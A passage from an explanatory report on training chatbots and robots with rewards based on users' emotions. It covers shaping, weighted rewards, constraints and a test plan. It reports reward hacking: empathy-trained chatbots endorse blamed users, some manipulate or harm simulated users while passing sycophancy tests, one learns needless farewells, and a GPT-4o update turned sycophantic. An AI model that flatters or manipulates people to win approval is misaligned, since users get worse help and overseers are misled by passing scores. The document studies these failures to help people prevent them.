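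Skills tests can also miss the distortion that matters most here. Zhang and colleagues tested six publicly released chatbots that other researchers had trained for empathy, including three versions from RLVER. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six more often endorsed authors who had been blamed and had asked for honesty. The increase was 3 to 6 points for the RLVER version trained with GRPO, while endorsement by another chatbot, Kardia-R1, rose from 30% to 64%. The developers had used different data, rewards and algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that emotional rewards caused these increases. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

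Even tests designed to detect sycophancy may miss it. The Qwen chatbots that Zhang and colleagues trained scored within about 4 points of the original model on a standard sycophancy benchmark, although their endorsement of blamed authors had risen by 6 to 25 points. Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on sycophancy and toxicity tests. If OpenAI's update passed because the tests were weak, good scores on similar tests are weak evidence that an emotional reward has done no harm.

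## Designing and testing a system to limit distortion

Designers can limit these distortions by restricting how much influence people's emotions have on what a system learns. The table orders the main options from the least influence to the most:

| Use of the emotional signal | What it can teach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that prompts a question or a human review | Nothing directly, because the policy stays fixed | Missed distress and many false alarms |
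| Guide to exploration | Which actions to try first | Slower learning, or a lasting bias if the guidance never ends |
| Term in the reward | A preference for actions that people enjoy | The system gives up some of the intended objective to please people |
| Whole reward | Everything the policy learns | Nothing corrects the system when pleasing people conflicts with helping them |

A chatbot can use emotion as an alarm, responding to signs of frustration by asking "Did that solve the problem?" or by passing the conversation to a human reviewer. The user's answer is explicit feedback about the task, so the emotional signal only determines when to ask. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages come from frustrated users, and the detector flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 30 messages from frustrated users and 95 from others, so about three-quarters of the questions go to people who weren't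 frustrated. These extra questions are a nuisance, but they don't teach the chatbot anything wrong. However, if developers later train the chatbot to set off fewer alarms, it could learn to soothe users without solving their problems.

When an emotional signal guides exploration, it changes which actions the system tries. In the driving experiment by Zadok and colleagues, the car had 27 collisions in 2,000 seconds when predicted smiles influenced its steering, compared with 38 when they didn't. But the predicted smiles had the same weight throughout, so their influence on the car was permanent.

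Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe a method, PIES, that phases the guidance out. The agent learns one estimate of each action's value from the task reward and another from the advice, which could be a person's smiles. It then picks the action with the highest value of

value under the task reward + ξ × value under the advice

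The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. In a test on a tiny grid, the adviser rewarded every move away from the goal, but the agent still learned the shortest route. An agent with good advice learned faster than one without any, both on a larger grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers set the phase-out speed to suit the advice, using C = 5 for the bad adviser on the tiny grid and C = 50 for the good one. Designers can't do this in advance if they don't know how reliable people's smiles are.

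Adding affect to the reward can also change what the system aims for. In all three driving tasks that McDuff and Kapoor tested, the system learned faster from a suitable mixture of task reward and predicted pulse than from either alone, but the designer has to find that mixture.

Some designers make affect the whole reward because nobody can specify the task, as RLVER's developers did for emotional support.

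### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus to a reward without changing which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of what can go wrong with other bonuses. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

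The method uses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is. Each time the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives the usual reward plus a shaping term:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent earns a bonus when it reaches a more promising state and pays it back when it leaves.

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by finishing a task on its fifth step. It can also clown around, which makes the person watching smile immediately and on every second step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, finishing the task returns

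0.95⁴ × 10 = 8.1

If each smile simply adds 1 to the reward, clowning for ever returns

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3

The best policy is then to keep seeking smiles and never finish the task. To use shaping instead, the designers include the person's expression in the state, with a potential of 1 for a smile and 0 for a neutral face. Clowning now has the following effect:

| Step | Change in expression | Shaping term | Discounted value |
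|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral to smiling | 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Smiling to neutral | 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.950 |
| 3 | Neutral to smiling | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| 4 | Smiling to neutral | −1 | −0.857 |

Each loss cancels the gain before it, so clowning returns 0 in total. Finishing the task still returns 8.1, so the robot does the task.

The same cancellation happens on every path. After T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

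γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same whatever the robot does next, so its potential can't affect the choice between actions. If the task continues forever, γᵀ approaches 0, so the last state's potential has no effect either. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the last term remains if the task ends, and designers can remove it by setting the final state's potential to 0.

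Forgetting this step would bring the original problem back. Suppose the robot can do a careful job worth 10 that leaves the person with a neutral expression, or a sloppy job worth 8 that leaves them smiling, and a smile has a potential of 3. Both jobs take five steps. The careful job returns 8.1, but the sloppy one returns

0.95⁴ × 8 + 0.95⁵ × 3 = 8.8

A chatbot with this fault would have a reason to end conversations on a pleasant note, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

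Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy, so designers can't assume such a bonus is safe unless they know more about the task.

Designers may find it hard to express people's reactions as a potential. One method automatically converts any kind of advice into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof that the method leaves the best policy unchanged. In their tiny grid, an agent that used the method with bad advice never settled on the shortest route. They corrected the method, which restored the guarantee, but then even good advice slowed learning.

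### What shaping gives up

Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, using affect for shaping can speed up learning but can't teach a preference that the task reward lacks. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a cup. One route takes five steps but passes close enough to a child to frighten her, while a route that avoids frightening her takes six. The returns are 8.1 and 7.7, so the best policy is still to take the shorter route, even if the shaping reflects the child's fear. If the designers want the robot to be considerate, they have to include consideration in the task reward.

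Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping learns the same way as one without shaping that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. If smiles set the potentials, they give the agent a head start that later experience can override. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

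The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that choices such as how an agent explores can prevent it from finding the best policy in a reasonable time. A misleading potential could therefore still affect a robot whose training stops early.

Shaping is of little use when developers train a chatbot on single replies. If the episode ends after each reply, the final potential is 0 and the shaping term is −Φ(conversation so far) for every possible reply, so it can't favour one reply over another. In longer conversations, shaping could help a chatbot learn which replies moved the user towards a solution, but only if a separate reward measures whether the problem was solved. Developers who want to use emotions to teach a better tone usually have no such reward.

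*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) provides evidence that shaping limits the damage from a noisy signal, although the signal in the study did not come from emotions. A vision-language model compared pairs of images and chose the one closer to a goal, such as an open window. The researchers trained a network on these choices, then either added its output directly to the task reward or used it as a potential.

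They tested both versions on five simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the model's choices were right 55% to 75% of the time. Adding the output directly interfered with learning in three. Shaping led to faster learning than the task reward alone in all five, but there were only five training runs for each version of each task.

In a further test, the researchers controlled how accurate the choices were. The robot learned to open a door even when every choice was wrong, and the choices began to speed up learning when about 60% of them were correct. This is encouraging for emotional signals, whose errors are often systematic. But the vision-language model had no mood for the robot to improve, so the experiment did not test whether shaping prevents manipulation. In theory, shaping removes the incentive to manipulate, provided that the task reward doesn't also depend on the person's feelings.

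### Weighted sums and constraints

If designers want affect to teach something the task reward lacks, they have to decide how much of the task they would give up for it. A weighted sum sets a price. In a simplified version of Meta's reward,

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + w × emotional reward

a change that adds 1 point of emotional reward pays off if it costs less than w / 0.7 points of helpfulness. With w = 0.3, the chatbot will give up as much as 0.43 points of helpfulness for each point of emotional reward, and with w = 0.1 as much as 0.14.

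The units of the two scores determine the trade-off between them, and therefore whether a weight of 0.3 is large or small. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the average heart score was 0.0221 for the baseline version and 0.0293 for the aggressive one, while helpfulness fell by 0.25. In the formula above, that change would add 0.002 points for hearts and subtract 0.175 for helpfulness, so the formula would not have rewarded it. The change occurred in Meta's chatbot because Meta trained each objective on separate prompts instead of adding the scores together.

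A constraint sets a floor instead of a price. The chatbot maximises the emotional reward, but only among replies that are helpful enough. The following invented scores are for three replies to the same prompt:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Emotional reward | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Accurate and kind | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
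| Vague and flattering | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

The kind reply has the higher weighted sum when w = 0.1, and the flattering one does when w = 0.3. A floor of 1.8 rules out the flattering reply, so the kind one is chosen. Lowering the weight has the same result here, but only until the chatbot finds more effective flattery. If the flattering reply scored 8 for emotional reward, its total would be 1.50 even with w = 0.1, and it would win again, whereas the floor would rule it out whatever its emotional score.

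Designers could require each reply to score at most 0.1 below the baseline chatbot's reply to the same prompt. Annotators would then prefer the baseline's reply no more than about 52.5% of the time. Designers can't use one minimum score for all prompts because helpfulness scores are only relative.

The floor should apply to each reply as well as to the average. Suppose a chatbot's replies score 2.0 for 98% of users and −3.0 for the other 2%. The average is 1.9, which would pass a floor of 1.8 even though some users get very bad replies. A common way to train with a constraint is to raise the weight on helpfulness automatically whenever the average falls below the floor. That doesn't prevent this problem, because it responds only to the average.

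A constraint also works only as well as the measure it uses. If the helpfulness model rewards agreement with the user, a sycophantic reply can satisfy the constraint. Han and colleagues, who proposed a helpfulness constraint for hearts, expect that it would still let the chatbot say goodbye when the user wants to end the conversation. They did not test it, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the unnecessary farewells.

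### Penalties for changing what people want

A helpfulness floor doesn't directly stop a system from changing what its users want. Nor does a KL penalty, which limits changes in the chatbot's wording but not in the user's goals. Designers could subtract a penalty for such changes:

penalised reward = emotional reward − λ × preference change caused by the system

The fitness chatbot could either help a runner train for a marathon or persuade her to give up the idea. With γ = 0.95, persuading her returned 2.31 and helping her returned 1.56. If persuading her counts as a preference change of 1 and λ is 0.8, persuading her returns 1.51, and helping her becomes the better choice.

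People's goals also change for reasons unrelated to the system, so it is hard to measure how much of a change the system caused. Designers could randomly assign some users to a chatbot that gives only factual answers. If 20% of those users drop their marathon plans within three months, compared with 35% of those with the trained chatbot, the training accounts for about 15 of the 35 percentage points. But this is an average, and the penalty has to apply to individual conversations during training. A model would have to predict the chatbot's effect on the user's goals in each one, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

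The penalty would also discourage some good advice. If the runner has a knee injury that training would make permanent, the chatbot should tell her, and she may well change her mind. The designers could exempt changes of mind that users would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts, but then someone would have to judge which ones qualify.

There is little evidence on whether such penalties would work with emotional rewards. The experiments with Meta's chatbot and RLVER did not test one. For now, measuring preference change when testing a finished system is probably more practical than putting an unreliable estimate of it into the reward.

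### A test plan

A company that wants to train a health-information chatbot on its users' emotional reactions should first define the intended objective without mentioning emotion, for example as the share of users who receive correct advice and solve their problem. If it waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to choose whichever measure improved.

The company then trains several versions that differ only in the weight of the emotional reward, as Meta did, and includes a version with a weight of 0. It should repeat the training several times at each weight, because two runs with the same settings can produce different chatbots. Two more versions would help explain any benefit. One learns from emotion scores shuffled between conversations, to check whether the reactions themselves contribute anything. The other learns from annotators' preference labels on the same prompts, to show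 whether emotional feedback works better than ordinary feedback.

Accuracy and sycophancy need separate scores, because a combined score could hide a rise in sycophancy behind better answers to easy questions. To measure sycophancy, the company can reuse the test with Reddit posts about conflicts. The test should include posts by blameless writers as well as blamed ones, since a chatbot that criticises everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

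The factual questions should include some from users who are sad or mistaken. Each question can appear in four versions, in which the user is neutral or sad and does or doesn't express a false belief about the answer. The correct answer is the same in all four, so any difference in accuracy comes from the added wording. In any test, the judge shouldn't be the emotion recogniser or user simulator that supplied the reward.

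Offline tests can't show whether users are better off. The company needs to ask them a month later whether the advice solved their problem, whether they regret following it, and whether they still have the goals they started with. It should also try to reach people who have stopped using the chatbot. If users who received bad advice tend to leave, a survey of only those who remain will make the advice look better than it is.

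The company should report results separately for different groups of users. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to harm as few as 2% of its simulated users. At that rate, a random sample of 500 real users would include only about ten such people, and failing all of them would raise the overall failure rate by at most 2 percentage points. The company should therefore recruit extra people from groups that may be at risk, such as those who are distressed or already depend heavily on a chatbot.

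The company also needs a stopping rule, which it sets before it sees any results. Suppose the rule is that no measure may be more than 2 points worse than at a weight of 0, and that a version that breaks this rule offline never reaches real users. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline tests* | | | | |
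| Accuracy, neutral users | 86% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Accuracy, sad and mistaken users | 78% | 78% | 77% | 69% |
| Undeserved agreement | 30% | 31% | 32% | 47% |
| *Live test* | | | | |
| Positive reactions | 20% | 23% | 26% | Not run |
| Problem solved after a month, all users | 61% | 63% | 63% | Not run |
| Problem solved after a month, distressed users | 55% | 57% | 48% | Not run |

The version with a weight of 0.3 fails the offline tests, although its accuracy with neutral users is almost unchanged. The version with a weight of 0.1 passes them and gets the most positive reactions, and its users solve as many problems overall as users of the 0.05 version. But it fails distressed users more often, so the company should choose 0.05.

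These conclusions depend on having enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 55% to 48%, the company would need about 800 distressed users for each version. If only one user in ten is distressed, it would need about 8,000 users per version unless it recruits distressed people specifically. For the offline tests, suppose two versions answer the same 2,000 questions, and on 10% of them one version is right and the other is wrong. The margin of error is then about 1.4 points, so a measured loss of 1 point could be a real loss of 2.4 points. A more cautious rule would require the whole margin of error to stay within the limit.

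The company should also decide in advance when to look at the live results. If it checks them every day and stops at the first bad figure, it will probably reject some good versions by chance.

A numerical rule can't detect problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, and afterward committed to blocking launches over qualitative evidence, even when trials with users look good. It also planned an optional early test phase in which users could give direct feedback. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, so a company should also keep an earlier version ready and decide who has the authority to switch back to it.
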